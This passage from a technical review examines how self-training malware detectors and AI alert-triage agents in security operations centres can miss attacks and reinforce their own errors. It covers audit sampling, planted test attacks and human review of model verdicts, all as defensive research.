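blended label = w × label A + (1 − w) × label B

A blend of 70% malware and 30% benign gets the label "70% malware", so the model learns to give intermediate scores to intermediate cases. ADAPT also creates altered copies of files by swapping in feature values from other files of the same class, and keeps a copy only if the current model still gives it the original label. Each month it retrains the model on the original labelled files, the new pseudo-labelled files and these artificial examples.

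The table gives the F1 scores for XGBoost, a common form of gradient boosting, which did best overall. The last column shows the result when the researchers retrained it on true labels without ADAPT's artificial examples:

| Collection and test period | No updates | ADAPT | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin (Android), July 2020 to December 2021 | 44.9% | 57.1% | 68.3% |
| APIGraph (Android), July 2013 to December 2018 | 66.5% | 73.2% | 85.5% |
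| BODMAS (Windows), April to September 2020 | 99.2% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| EMBER (Windows), February to December 2018 | 92.3% | 93.5% | 93.1% |
| PDF files, six weeks in 2012 | 97.9% | 98.6% | 99.2% |

ADAPT helped most on the Android collections, where the unchanged model had lost the most. On Drebin, it closed about half of the gap to a model with true labels but still missed 56.6% of the malware. On APIGraph, it reduced the share of malware missed from 42.7% to 22.2%, while the false positive rate rose from 0.97% to 2.26%. Wrong malware labels had built up on APIGraph, especially after the first four years. With other kinds of model, ADAPT sometimes made the results slightly worse. For example, a random forest's F1 on BODMAS fell from 96.3% to 96.1%.

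ADAPT is described as a self-training method, but it used more human labels than that suggests. For Drebin, the researchers trained the first model on 23,636 labelled apps from 2019 and used another 11,326, from the first half of 2020, to choose the thresholds and other settings. A SOC tuning such a system would also need reliable labels from after the original training period. On EMBER, the researchers reused the settings from BODMAS, and ADAPT still improved XGBoost's performance.

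They also removed the parts one at a time and tested each version on six months of APIGraph. With a single high threshold for both classes, the random forest missed 31.2% of the malware instead of 26.6%, because the changed malware no longer entered its training data. Removing mixup made the neural network miss 27.8% instead of 21.4%, but hardly affected the random forest.

Much of ADAPT's gain therefore comes from pseudo-labelled malware, which a SOC that learns only from its own closures would not have. Such a SOC could copy the high threshold for benign labels, but it would have no equivalent of the low threshold that lets the model learn what new attacks look like. It could get attack examples from the alerts it escalates if analysts recognise the attacks among them. ADAPT also has no defence against an attacker who plants misleading files in the unlabelled data, a problem Alam and colleagues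 leave to future work.

### LFreeDA's fresh start each month

With MORPH and ADAPT, last month's model labels this month's files, so an error can pass from one model to the next. *LFreeDA* (Li and Bertino, 2025) avoids this by training a new labelling model from scratch each month, using the original labelled files and the new unlabelled ones but no earlier pseudo-labels.

The process has three steps:

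1. LFreeDA turns each program into a small greyscale image, in which every byte becomes a pixel. A neural network learns a description of the images that is useful for telling malware from harmless programs but does not reveal whether a program is old or new. The network can then apply what it learned from the old labels to the new files.
2. The network labels the new files. LFreeDA keeps a label only if the network is at least 95% confident and the file resembles others with the same label. This second check can catch a file that the network has confidently put in the wrong class.
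3. A different model trains on the old labels and the selected new ones. It uses each program's control-flow graph, a map of the order in which its blocks of instructions can run, which contains more information about behaviour than the image does.

Li and Bertino tested the system on Windows malware from 2024. They used malware from March to May as the original labelled data and updated the system five times between July and November, each time testing it on the following month. Between 27% and 50% of the malware families each month had not appeared the month before. The final model averaged 82% accuracy and 79% F1. Its F1 was 9.1 to 11.1 percentage points higher than that of models without updates, and 2.0 to 3.4 points lower than that of models updated with true labels.

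The selection step kept 61% of the files and raised the accuracy of the pseudo-labels from 79.8% to 88.2%, so about one in eight of the labels that LFreeDA trained on was wrong. Starting with a new network each month stops these errors from passing into the next month's labelling model. But if the original labelled data leads the network to misclassify some kind of malware, each new network may make the same mistake.

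LFreeDA's average accuracy was about the same as that of the system in *Revisiting Concept Drift in Windows Malware Detection*, which had true labels for 300 of the new files. The comparison is rough because the earlier test covered only two monthly updates. On another Windows collection, in which the new malware came from a single unfamiliar group, LFreeDA reached 98% accuracy, matching the earlier system when that system had 50 labels.

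LFreeDA did much worse on a collection with seven malware families, some of which had fewer than 60 new files each. Its accuracy there was 52.9%, lower than the earlier system achieved with only ten true labels per class. Li and Bertino found that LFreeDA worked well for classes with at least 244 unlabelled files. They also assume that the new data contain the same classes as the old.

Both conditions would be hard to meet in a SOC. The later Illinois data covered only three true attacks, so most months had very few or no alerts from true attacks. The harmless programs in the LFreeDA tests had no dates, and Li and Bertino assumed that such programs change little over time. A SOC's harmless alerts can change in a day, for example when someone installs new software.

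### What 50 human labels a month can buy

An analyst can review about 80 apps a day, according to an estimate that Haque, Kamol and colleagues (2025), in *CITADEL*, cite. At that rate, labelling 50 apps a month takes less than a day. Alam and colleagues measured what those 50 labels add for XGBoost on the two Android collections:

| Monthly update | F1 on Drebin | F1 on APIGraph |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9% | 66.5% |
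| ADAPT, no new human labels | 57.1% | 73.2% |
| 50 human labels, apps chosen at random | 62.5% | 79.2% |
| 50 human labels, apps the model is least sure about | 81.3% | 88.7% |
| The same 50 human labels, plus ADAPT | 81.7% | 89.4% |

Fifty labels cover about 4% of a month's apps in Drebin and less than 2% in APIGraph. Even for randomly chosen apps, these labels raised scores more than ADAPT alone did. Choosing the apps whose predictions were least certain, a form of active learning, roughly doubled the gain on Drebin. The scores in these rows are also higher than the 68.3% and 85.5% that the same kind of model scored when the researchers retrained it on true labels. The runs must therefore have differed in other ways, so small differences between the rows mean little.

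Adding ADAPT to active learning barely changed F1, but on APIGraph the share of malware missed fell from 15.8% to 9.6%, while the false positive rate rose from 0.36% to 0.79%. That could be worthwhile where a missed attack does far more harm than a false alarm. On Drebin, the share missed fell only from 29.0% to 27.8%.

Pseudo-labels can also supplement a limited number of human labels. Alam, Fieblinger and colleagues compared a model that received 100 human labels every month with one that received 100 every other month and updated itself with MORPH in between. The two performed about equally well, so MORPH halved the number of human labels needed. When they gave a stronger active-learning system 100 human labels every month and used MORPH on the remaining apps, its F1 rose by 3.46%. They also found that regular human labels limited self-poisoning.

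CITADEL combines the two kinds of label in every update. Its features are many yes-or-no facts about an app, such as whether it asks for permission to send text messages. For each unlabelled app, CITADEL makes one copy with about 1% of the features flipped and another with about 5% flipped. If the model is at least 95% confident in its prediction for the first copy, that prediction becomes the pseudo-label for the second. When the heavier changes hide a familiar sign of malware, the model is trained to reach the same prediction from other signs, and it may learn new ones.

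This method comes from image recognition, where the copies are rotated or recoloured pictures. When Haque and colleagues used the image version on malware without adapting it, the model missed all the malware in their four collections. The changes have to make sense for the data, and this would be a problem for alerts too, because changing one field, such as the country of a login, can change the right verdict.

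CITADEL chooses apps for human labelling with a score that adds three measures, each scaled to run from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − margin) + distance + (1 − confidence)

The confidence is the probability of the more likely class, and the margin is the difference between the two classes' probabilities. The distance measures how far the app is from the nearest labelled app in the model's internal representation. With only two classes, the margin and the confidence contain the same information (a confidence of 80% always means a margin of 60 points), so the score in effect counts the model's uncertainty twice and the app's unfamiliarity once. The distance is still useful because a new kind of malware may be far from every labelled example even when the model classifies it as benign with high confidence.

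Haque and colleagues tested CITADEL on four Android collections. The first row below shows its F1 without updates after training on data of which 40% had labels:

| Human labels per month | APIGraph, 2012–2018 | Chen-AZ, 2019–2021 | LAMDA, 2013–2025 | MaMaDroid, 2013–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 67.2% | 59.4% | 30.9% | 26.2% |
| 50 | 90.1% | 72.7% | 70.9% | 30.9% |
| 100 | 91.9% | 75.7% | 73.8% | 37.6% |
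| 200 | 92.6% | 76.1% | 75.4% | 40.8% |
| 400 | 93.5% | 82.7% | 77.7% | 44.9% |

On APIGraph and LAMDA, the first 50 human labels a month brought most of the improvement, and the next 350 added only a few points. The updated models also learned from new pseudo-labels, so the human labels don't account for all of the improvement. The best earlier active-learning system, which learns only from human labels, also received 50 a month. It scored 89.2% on APIGraph but 37.4% on LAMDA, where it flagged 93.7% of the harmless apps. The pseudo-labels may therefore matter more over long periods of strong change, although the two systems also differ in how they choose apps for humans to label.

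The MaMaDroid column shows that human labels do not always make a detector accurate. Haque and colleagues built that collection from a much smaller set of LAMDA's apps and described them with different features. Four hundred labels covered nearly half of a typical month's apps, yet CITADEL still missed 52.7% of the malware. In the full LAMDA collection, 50 labels helped far more, although they covered less than 1% of a month's apps. If the features do not separate malware from harmless apps, a correct label on one app does little to help a detector classify others.

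A SOC might get less from active learning than these tables suggest. Its analysts usually see the alerts the model is unsure about anyway, and a rule that selects doubtful cases will mostly miss attacks whose alerts the model confidently closes. CITADEL's distance measure would find some of these attacks, but only a random audit of closed alerts gives every one of them a chance of human review.

### When agents write to a shared memory

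A language-model agent can also pass on its errors through what it stores for later investigations. Plotnikov, Benhemo and colleagues (2026), in *The Context Flywheel*, measured how often an expert would accept what such agents propose to store. The researchers work for Sola Security, whose agents investigate security findings using a shared map. The map records how types of computing resource relate to each other, such as which deployment created a piece of cloud software. If the map lacks a relationship that an agent needs, the agent writes a database query to work it out and proposes adding it to the map.

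Automatic checks remove proposals that are malformed, return nothing, duplicate an existing relationship or apply to only one organisation. A security expert then accepts, edits or rejects the rest. An accepted relationship becomes available to the agents in every organisation that has both types of resource, so a single wrong one could mislead many investigations.

The expert reviewed 656 proposals from 21 organisations and accepted 278 (42%). The expert accepted 107 of these (16% of all proposals) as the agents had written them, and the other 171 needed editing. If the company had stored everything that passed the automatic checks, more than half of the new relationships would have been wrong by the expert's standard.

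How often agents had proposed a relationship did not help predict whether the expert would accept it. The expert accepted 47% of those proposed once and 42% of those proposed five or more times. The researchers also trained a simple classifier on how often each relationship had come up and in how many organisations. Given one accepted and one rejected proposal, it ranked the accepted one higher 51% of the time, about the same as chance.

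Plotnikov and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that agents write the same flawed query whenever they meet the same common finding. About a third of the rejected proposals linked two resources only because they belonged to the same account, region or project. An agent could make that mistake in any organisation, and each repetition would seem to confirm it. A SOC takes the same risk if it suppresses a type of alert because its agents have closed that type hundreds of times. If the agents closed them all for the same bad reason, the repeated closures add no evidence.

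How a query matched the two resources predicted the expert's decisions much better. A classifier that used the expert's rules about these matches ranked an accepted proposal above a rejected one 78% of the time. It would probably do worse on future proposals, because the expert wrote the rules after making these decisions. The strictest rules would have removed 27% of the proposals before review, including 3% of the good ones. One in five rejected proposals broke none of the rules.

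The researchers also gave the rules to two current language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and took the stricter of their two verdicts. The models' agreement with the expert scored 0.62, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Applying the strictest rules and then the models would have left the expert with 48% of the proposals. The expert had accepted 77% of those and rejected the rest. The filters would also have discarded 14% of the relationships that the expert accepted. These results come from one expert's review of one batch, and the researchers did not measure whether the accepted relationships improved later investigations.

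## Finding missed attacks among alerts nobody reviewed

Plotnikov and colleagues could count their agents' bad proposals because an expert reviewed all 656 proposals. A SOC that closes alerts automatically cannot tell how many attacks it missed unless it examines some of the closed alerts or finds evidence elsewhere.

### Why closing an alert hides its label

Lakkaraju and colleagues described the general difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail as their main example. A court finds out whether a defendant will miss a court date only if the judge releases that defendant. The recorded outcomes therefore come only from defendants whom judges chose to release, and a risk model that works well for those defendants may work badly for those they detained.

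*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the same thing happens wherever an earlier decision screens people in or out. It also makes new systems hard to test. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the test data come from the decision process that the new system is supposed to improve.

When a model closes an alert in a SOC, no analyst reviews it, so its true label remains unknown. In the earlier example, the model closes 6,000 of 10,000 alerts, and analysts find 45 attack alerts among the other 4,000. Without more evidence, the number of missed attack alerts could be anything from 0 to 6,000, and the false negative rate anything from 0% to 99%.

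An analyst can go back and label an alert that was closed without review, as long as the SOC has kept the logs and they still show whether the alert came from an attack. A court can't do the same for a defendant it detained before trial, because that person never had the chance to miss the court date.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives exact estimates under two conditions. "Conditional missing at random" means that, among cases with the same recorded data, whether a label is missing does not depend on what the label is. "Strict overlap" means that every kind of case has some minimum chance of getting a label. Analysts who choose which closed alerts to reopen may break the first condition by acting on knowledge they never recorded. Closing every alert below a threshold breaks the second, because those alerts have no chance of review.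 A random audit meets both conditions by design.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies models whose decisions also change how people behave. In one example, learning only from accepted cases leads to a model arbitrarily far from the one that learning from all cases would eventually produce.

Lakkaraju and colleagues' own method, contraction, uses differences between decision-makers. A lenient judge releases some people whom a strict judge would detain, so the lenient judge's records include outcomes missing from the strict judge's. A SOC could try something similar if some of its analysts escalate far more alerts than others. The method would not help with a single model that applies one threshold to everything, because there is no other, more cautious decision-maker to compare it with.

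### Police patrols that follow past findings

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, showed how decisions based on selective labels can reinforce themselves. They studied software that sends police to the places with the most crime in earlier records. Their model is an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each of two neighbourhoods. Each day the police draw a ball, go to the neighbourhood of that colour and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

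If both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the police never learn that the rates are equal. The long-run share of red balls depends on the starting balls and on chance. With one ball of each colour at the start, every long-run share is equally likely. If the rates differ even slightly, say 10% and 11%, the police eventually go only to the neighbourhood with the higher rate.

Ensign and colleagues simulated this with drug-crime data from Oakland, California. They compared two areas with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, so the first should have received 56.7% of the patrols. In their urn model, it eventually received all of them. Residents report crimes regardless of where the police patrol, so including those reports weakened the feedback loop. When these reports and the crimes found by patrols are weighted equally, the researchers' formula gives the first area about 60% of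 the patrols, still above the 56.7% it should receive.

They propose discounting crimes found in places that the police visit often. If the police spend 90% of their days in one of two neighbourhoods, the software should ignore 90% of the crimes they find there but only 10% of those they find in the other, so that equal crime rates produce equal records. In simulations, this brought the predictions of PredPol, a commercial policing system, close to the correct ratio, although they remained noisy. The method assumes that recorded crimes reflect the true rates, which the researchers acknowledge is often false.

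Alert triage has a similar loop. Analysts find attacks only among the alerts they examine, and they pay more attention to categories in which they recently found attacks. Reports from customers correspond to calls from residents.

The analogy fails in an important way, though, because the urn model includes crimes but not patrols, whereas a SOC normally divides the attacks it finds by the alerts it reviews. Suppose analysts review 900 alerts from a category with an 11% attack rate and 100 from one with a 10% rate. They find about 99 attacks in the first and 10 in the second, but the estimated rates are still 11% and 10%. Uneven attention alone does not distort these estimates, but they go wrong when reviews stop or when the SOC counts alerts closed without review as benign.

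A threshold for closing alerts can also end all reviews of a category at once, whereas the police in the urn model always have some chance of visiting the neglected area, however small it becomes. Crime rates in the model are also fixed, but attackers who learn what a SOC ignores can do more of it.

### When closures change the detectors

The loop becomes harder to inspect when a SOC uses closures to adjust its detectors. Ndichu and colleagues see promise in this feedback because confirmed false positives could show which rules need changing. But they found that the field lacks a formal, auditable interface for it, and they warn of suppression drift and blind spots that attackers control.

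Suppression drift is the gradual spread of suppression beyond the alerts that first justified it. For example, a SOC might suppress failed-login alerts from one backup server, then from every server in the same group, then from the whole network segment. Each step could look reasonable given the alerts still visible after the previous one.

An ordinary audit would not reveal attacks missed because a detector was suppressed, since it samples closed alerts and a suppressed detector produces none. The SOC could keep the detector recording matches in a hidden queue and audit a random sample of them. It could also record which closures led to each suppression rule, who approved the rule and when it expires. For automated decisions in general, Ndichu and colleagues recommend audit logs that nobody can alter, records that investigators can read, enforced limits on what the software may do, and regular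 tests by people acting as attackers.

An attacker could try to create a blind spot by repeatedly triggering an alert with harmless activity until the SOC suppresses it. Turcotte and colleagues consider this a low risk for AACT, because the attacker would have to keep fooling analysts and would probably find it easier to avoid the detectors. Their argument depends on AACT learning from analysts, because if a system counts its own closures as evidence, the attacker only needs to fool the model.

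Automatic performance checks may also fail to reveal missed attacks. *Context-Aware Web Attack Detection in Open-Source SIEM Systems* (Alboushy, Jafar and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that retrains itself when its accuracy on analyst-labelled events falls below 90%. When new types of attack appeared in a test, its F1 score fell from 0.905 to 0.465, and retraining on old and new examples raised it to 0.814. The check worked because the new attacks had labels. If the classifier had closed them and nobody had reviewed them, they would not have been in the labelled set. Accuracy is also a weak trigger, because a model that closed every alert in a category where 10% were attacks would miss all of those attacks and still be 90% accurate.

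### Weighting an audit sample

To draw an audit sample, the SOC picks closed alerts at random, and analysts judge them without seeing the model's verdict. Every closed alert has a known chance of selection, so the SOC can work out how many unreviewed alerts each reviewed one represents.

This is the weighted version of Ensign and colleagues' remedy. Statisticians call it inverse-probability weighting, and its best-known form, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, dates from 1952. To estimate the share of alerts that came from attacks, the SOC calculates:

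estimated attack rate = Σ (yᵢ / πᵢ) / Σ (1 / πᵢ)

Both sums are over the reviewed alerts, where yᵢ is 1 if alert i came from an attack and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the alert's chance of being reviewed. An alert that was certain to be reviewed counts once, and one with a 5% chance counts 20 times.

The earlier example of a category whose attack rate rises from 1% to 10% shows the effect of the weights. In the first month, analysts found 10 attacks among the category's 1,000 alerts. The SOC closes alerts in this category automatically as long as its estimated attack rate is below 2%.

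Suppose the SOC now audits 5% of its closures. In the second month, analysts review 50 of the 1,000 alerts and can expect to find 5 attacks. If the SOC pools these with the first month's results, the estimate is 15 / 1,050, or 1.4%, and the category stays closed. If it instead gives each audited alert a weight of 20, the 50 alerts count as 1,000 and the 5 attacks as 100. The estimate is 110 / 2,000, or 5.5%, and the category reopens.

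If the audits continue and each finds 5 attacks, the pooled estimate does eventually pass 2%:

| End of month | Alerts reviewed | Attacks found | Unweighted estimate | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 50 | 5 | 1.4% | 5.5% (reopens) |
| 3 | 50 | 5 | 1.8% | – |
| 4 | 50 | 5 | 2.2% (reopens) | – |

Without weights, the category reopens two months later than it would with them, and by then the SOC has missed 285 attack alerts instead of 95. The first month's 1,000 reviews count for far too much, because the SOC reviewed 20 times as many alerts that month as in any later month.

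Chance can still affect the result. The weighted estimate reaches 2% only if the second month's audit finds at least two attacks, and there is about a 3% chance that it finds fewer. Weights also magnify chance findings, so even if the true rate had stayed at 1%, there would have been about a 9% chance of finding two attacks and reopening the category unnecessarily. That mistake would add a month of extra reviews, which may be much less harmful than missing 95 more attack alerts.

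The 5.5% figure averages two very different months. The second month's audit alone gives an estimate of 10%, which is a better guide to the current risk but is based on only 50 reviews. With 5 attacks found in 50 alerts, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 3% to 22%.

The weights are correct only if the SOC records each alert's chance of selection when it draws the sample. AACT, for instance, samples each category equally, so its weights would differ between categories. The calculation also assumes that auditors recognise the attacks they see.

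### How many reviews rare attacks need

Attacks made up a tenth of the alerts in that example. When they are much rarer, a small audit will usually find no missed attacks. In the earlier example, the model closed 6,000 alerts, including 5 attack alerts, and caught the other 45, so its false negative rate was 10%. A 5% audit would review 300 closures and have a 77% chance of finding none of the five, in which case the SOC would estimate a rate of 0%. If the audit found one, that alert would count as 20 missed attacks, and the estimate would be 20 / (20 + 45), or 31%. Finding more would raise the estimate further, so this audit cannot produce an estimate close to the true rate.

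If a share p of closures are attacks, the chance that n random reviews find none is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.1%, 1,000 reviews find no attacks 37% of the time. To rule out a rate of 0.1% or more with 95% confidence, the SOC needs enough reviews to bring that chance down to 5%, which takes about 3,000. A handy approximation is to divide 3 by the rate. The costs below use the earlier figure of $25 per review:

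| Attack rate to rule out | Reviews needed, all finding no attack | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | $7,500 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $75,000 |
| 0.05% | 5,990 | $150,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | $749,000 |

The 0.05% row shows the break-even rate from the earlier example, in which a missed attack cost $50,000. To show that its closures met that standard, a SOC would have to spend as much on reviews as three missed attacks would cost.

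These numbers apply only if every review finds a harmless alert. If the true rate is 0.05%, there is only a 22% chance that 3,000 reviews will find no attacks, even though the closures meet the 0.1% standard. If the audit finds one attack, the SOC needs about 4,700 reviews in total to rule out a rate of 0.1%.

The number of reviews needed hardly depends on how many alerts the SOC closes, which favours large providers. AACT closed about 1.9 million alerts in six months, and 3,000 reviews would be less than 0.2% of them. A small SOC that closes 6,000 alerts a month would have to review half of them to reach the same standard in one month. It could combine several months of audits, but an attack that began recently would then have less effect on the estimate.

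Even a large provider could not review 3,000 alerts from every category. The data that Turcotte and colleagues used to develop AACT contained 4,002 categories, of which 2,246 produced 99.8% of the alerts. Covering just these 2,246 would take 6.7 million reviews, more than twice the number of alerts that AACT processed in six months of live use. The overall rate of missed attacks could therefore be below 0.1% even if most of the closed alerts in one category were attacks.

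A random sample is also more likely to include attacks that set off many alerts. A random audit of 5% of closed alerts has a 64% chance of including at least one alert from an attack with 20 closed alerts, but only a 5% chance of including the alert from an attack with one.

### Reviewing some closures more often than others

A SOC can find more attacks with the same number of reviews if it has some idea of where the model goes wrong. It can use stratified sampling, dividing the closed alerts into groups and sampling more heavily from those where it expects more errors. It then weights the results to correct for the different sampling rates.

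Suppose 500 of the 6,000 closed alerts had scores just below the threshold, and these include four of the five missed attack alerts. If the SOC uses 200 of its 300 reviews on this group and 100 on the other 5,500 alerts, its chance of finding at least one attack rises from 23% to 87%.

But if the model was confident about all five, they are all among the other 5,500, and the chance of finding any falls to about 9%. The weighted estimate would still be right on average over many audits, but a single audit would probably find none of them, and one that did find an attack would count it as 55. Stratifying by the model's score therefore works badly for confident errors, which self-training is also most likely to reinforce. Groups based on other facts, such as how important the machine is or how unfamiliar the alert looks, depend less on the model's judgement.

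Banks face the same choice when they look for card fraud. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) notes that investigators catch fraud and produce training labels in the same step. Checking the most suspicious transactions catches the most fraud today. Checking others may reveal something new, but only about 0.2% of the transactions in its data were fraudulent, so most of those checks find nothing. A busy SOC would be under the same pressure to use its audit on alerts that already look suspicious. Setting a fixed minimum review rate for every group prevents any kind of closure from going entirely unreviewed.

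### Planting attacks to see whether anyone notices

The SOC can also create attacks, so that it knows the right answer in advance. *SAIBERSOC* (Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues, 2020) took the idea from LIGO, an observatory that detects gravitational waves. Physicists cannot know when a real wave will arrive, so they add artificial signals to the data and check whether the system finds them.

SAIBERSOC tests a SOC's analysts by inserting recorded attack traffic into the network they monitor. It keeps a library of attack steps, such as a port scan or a break-in through a known flaw. It combines several steps into a complete attack and changes the addresses to match the organisation's own machines. The analysts are not told the time, target or type of attack. Software then compares their reports with the attack that was inserted.

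Rosso and colleagues tested the method on 124 students, who worked in 63 groups at a university's real SOC installation. Half of the groups used the default detection rules. For the others, the researchers had switched off 2,753 rules that reported activity of no concern to the university, such as the use of chat software. All groups received the same two planted attacks in 50 minutes of recorded traffic.

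One attack set off several high-priority alerts, and 31% of the groups with the default rules reported it, compared with 39% of the groups with fewer irrelevant alerts. The second attack set off only one such alert, and 28% of the default-rule groups reported it, compared with 55% of the others. Overall, 57% of the default-rule groups and 71% of the others found at least one attack, a difference that could be due to chance.

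Professional analysts would probably do better than these students, who had about half an hour of training. But the researchers had told the students to expect at least one attack, and a real analyst would not know whether there was one. The recorded traffic might also have contained real attacks, although a check of its most significant alerts found none.

Planting attacks lets a SOC estimate the false negative rate directly with relatively few tests. If a SOC plants 59 attacks chosen at random from a collection and its triage model escalates all of them, the SOC can be 95% confident that the model misses fewer than 5% of the attacks in that collection. An audit would need thousands of reviews to support a similar claim.

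The claim covers only the kinds of attack in the collection, so a technique that nobody at the SOC knows about could still get through every time. Planted attacks also do not show how common real ones are, so the SOC cannot calculate the false omission rate from them. A planted attack that sets off no alert tests the detectors rather than the triage.

Replayed network traffic is harder to use for testing language-model agents, because it leaves no trace on the machine that it supposedly attacked. An agent that searches that machine's logs will find no evidence of the attack, and the agents in ALERT-BENCH often closed an alert for that reason. An agent could therefore fail the test on an attack that it would have recognised in real life. It could also pass just by recognising the addresses, if the test always uses the same ones. Rosso and colleagues suggest extending the library to events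 on the machines themselves, which would make the tests more realistic. The SOC also has to keep planted alerts out of its training data and live statistics, or a series of tests would make an ordinary category look dangerous.

### Waiting for missed attacks to come to light

People sometimes report missed attacks later, as they did with the two events that AACT missed. These reports require no work from the SOC and do not depend on the model's verdict, but they can take a long time to arrive. Wei and colleagues cite a 2025 IBM report that put the time to identify and contain a breach at 241 days. If the SOC deletes its logs after 90 days, investigators may be unable to trace the breach to the alert that should have revealed it.

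Card fraud usually comes to light much sooner. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured the delays in a working fraud-detection system. Of the cards used for fraud, 1% were blocked within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days. A cardholder can see an unfamiliar payment on a statement, whereas someone whose files an attacker has copied may see nothing unusual.

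*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains that an estimate based on the labels that have arrived is biased if the delay is related to the model's decision or the true label. If the delay is related to neither, the estimate is only out of date.

In a security operations centre (SOC), the delay before an alert gets a correct label depends on whether the first verdict was right and on the kind of attack. Analysts at Sophos reach a verdict on most of the alerts they triage within 1 to 16 minutes, but a wrongly closed alert may wait months for a correction. The most recent figures will therefore nearly always look too good, because some mistakes have not yet been found. Victims usually notice ransomware because it locks their files and displays a demand for payment, but an attacker who quietly reads email may never be discovered.

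### Asking a second model

A second model can check every closed alert and send analysts the ones it would have escalated. At AIDA's cost of 11 cents per alert, checking 6,000 closed alerts would cost $660, compared with $150,000 for analysts.

Using the two models' results to estimate how many attacks both missed can give too low a count if the models tend to miss the same ones. Suppose 50 alerts come from attacks. The first model escalates 45 of them, and the second flags 45, including 43 that the first model caught. The first model therefore missed five, and three of those got past both models. The SOC doesn't know the total is 50, but it can estimate the total by assuming that the two models make their mistakes independently. The second model's catch rate for all attack alerts would then be 43 / 45, or 96%, and the total would be 45 / 0.96, or about 47. The SOC would conclude that the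 first model missed two attack alerts and that the second model found both.

The estimate is too low because the models tend to miss the same attacks, as did the five methods that Tsegai and colleagues compared. A second model built on a different language model might share fewer of these misses. But two models can still make the same error because they search the same incomplete logs or learned from the same analysts' mistakes.

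A second model is more useful for choosing which alerts to review than for estimating how many missed attacks remain. Analysts could review every closed alert that the second model would have escalated, along with a random 5% of the rest. In the example, both models missed three attack alerts, so only the random sample could include them, and it has a 14% chance of including at least one.

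## Human review as analysts hand over decisions

Audits, planted attacks and second models all depend on a person who can recognise an attack during review. How often reviewers do so depends partly on whether they have already seen the model's verdict. An analyst who opens an alert with no verdict attached has a harder job than one who sees "benign, 95% confident" at the top, but is freer to disagree with the model.

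### Four ways to share the decision

A SOC can divide the work between analysts and a model in four ways, and can use several at once for different kinds of alert:

| Arrangement | Errors a person can catch | Label that results |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst decides before seeing the model's verdict | Any that the analyst's own investigation reveals | Independent |
| The analyst approves or rejects the model's verdict | Those visible in the model's evidence, and any others the analyst looks for | Ratified |
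| The analyst audits a random sample of closed alerts | Those in the sample | Independent for the sample if auditors can't see the verdict; model labels for the rest |
| The analyst is absent | None, until a later outcome exposes one | Model label |

Having analysts decide before they see the model's label takes about as long as manual triage, so it saves little or no time, but it provides a real second opinion. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of whether language models rely too much on security tools, also reviews research on people and notes that making them decide before they see a recommendation reduces over-reliance.

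Analysts who judge an alert before seeing the model's label can still be influenced by it if they are allowed to change their verdict afterwards. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25% of a tissue sample, then saw an AI system's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their answer to agree with the AI. Twenty-nine of these changes corrected a mistake, and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Those 38 are about 7% of all assessments, but that total includes cases where the AI was right, so the rate among cases where it was wrong must have been higher. A SOC that wants independent labels should therefore save the analyst's first verdict before revealing the model's.

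How well analysts review verdicts depends a lot on how easy the verdicts are to check. According to research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool*, an explanation can make people rely on a system too much, but it reduces this overreliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. An analyst can quickly confirm that a server's address belongs to Microsoft, but confirming that an agent has not overlooked a log may take as long as the original investigation.

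The choice of cases also affects how carefully people review labels. *In Automation We Trust* (Iuzzolino, Umada and colleagues, 2020) reports a study in which people reviewed a classifier's labels for images. Those who saw only high-confidence labels changed significantly fewer of them and trusted the classifier more afterwards. The images were unrelated to security, but a SOC that starts by asking analysts to approve the closures with the highest confidence may create the same conditions.

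### Elastic's rise from 60% to 92%

Elastic, which sells software for searching logs and detecting attacks, uses that software in its own SOC. In August 2026 it published *Inside Elastic's agentic SOC*, which describes how its language-model agents came to agree with its analysts much more often.

At first, the agents had access to little beyond the alert and the logs they searched, and their verdicts matched the analysts' about 60% of the time. They also added a long summary to every case. Analysts found that reading a paragraph of wrong information took longer than doing the triage themselves, so they stopped reading the summaries.

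Elastic kept the same models but gave them more context:

- the investigation guide that Elastic's engineers write for each detection rule, which sometimes has separate instructions for the agents;
- staff records, which show whether the user joined within the past 90 days, will leave within the next 90, or works in a higher-risk department;
- cases from the past 30 days that involved the same rule, with the analysts' verdicts and notes.

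Three agents now handle each case in turn. The first looks for patterns in past cases and runs no searches. The second follows the investigation guide, searches for more evidence and gives a verdict with a confidence level. The third writes a short summary of the findings, which goes into the case file and to the team's Slack channel. With these changes, agreement between the agents and the analysts rose to 92%.

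The past cases let the agents learn from disagreements without retraining. If an agent has repeatedly called something suspicious and analysts have closed it as a false positive, the first agent can read their notes to find out why. Under its instructions, the analyst's chosen closure reason "should be seen as the truth", and so should the analyst's written summary.

This works well when the analysts are right, but the agents also learn the analysts' mistakes, as a classifier trained on the wrongly closed 3CX alerts would.

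Elastic then added a "Close Case: AI Correct" button to the Slack messages. One click assigns the case to the analyst, fills in the closure notes, tags the case and closes it. Elastic reports that its analysts now clear most alerts this way.

An analyst may click after a careful check or after a glance at the verdict, and both produce the same ratified label. If the automatic notes go into the field that the agents treat as an analyst's explanation, an agent could later mistake its own reasoning for independent confirmation. If the tag identifies one-click closures, Elastic could avoid this by leaving those cases out of the history that its agents read, or by marking them as approvals.

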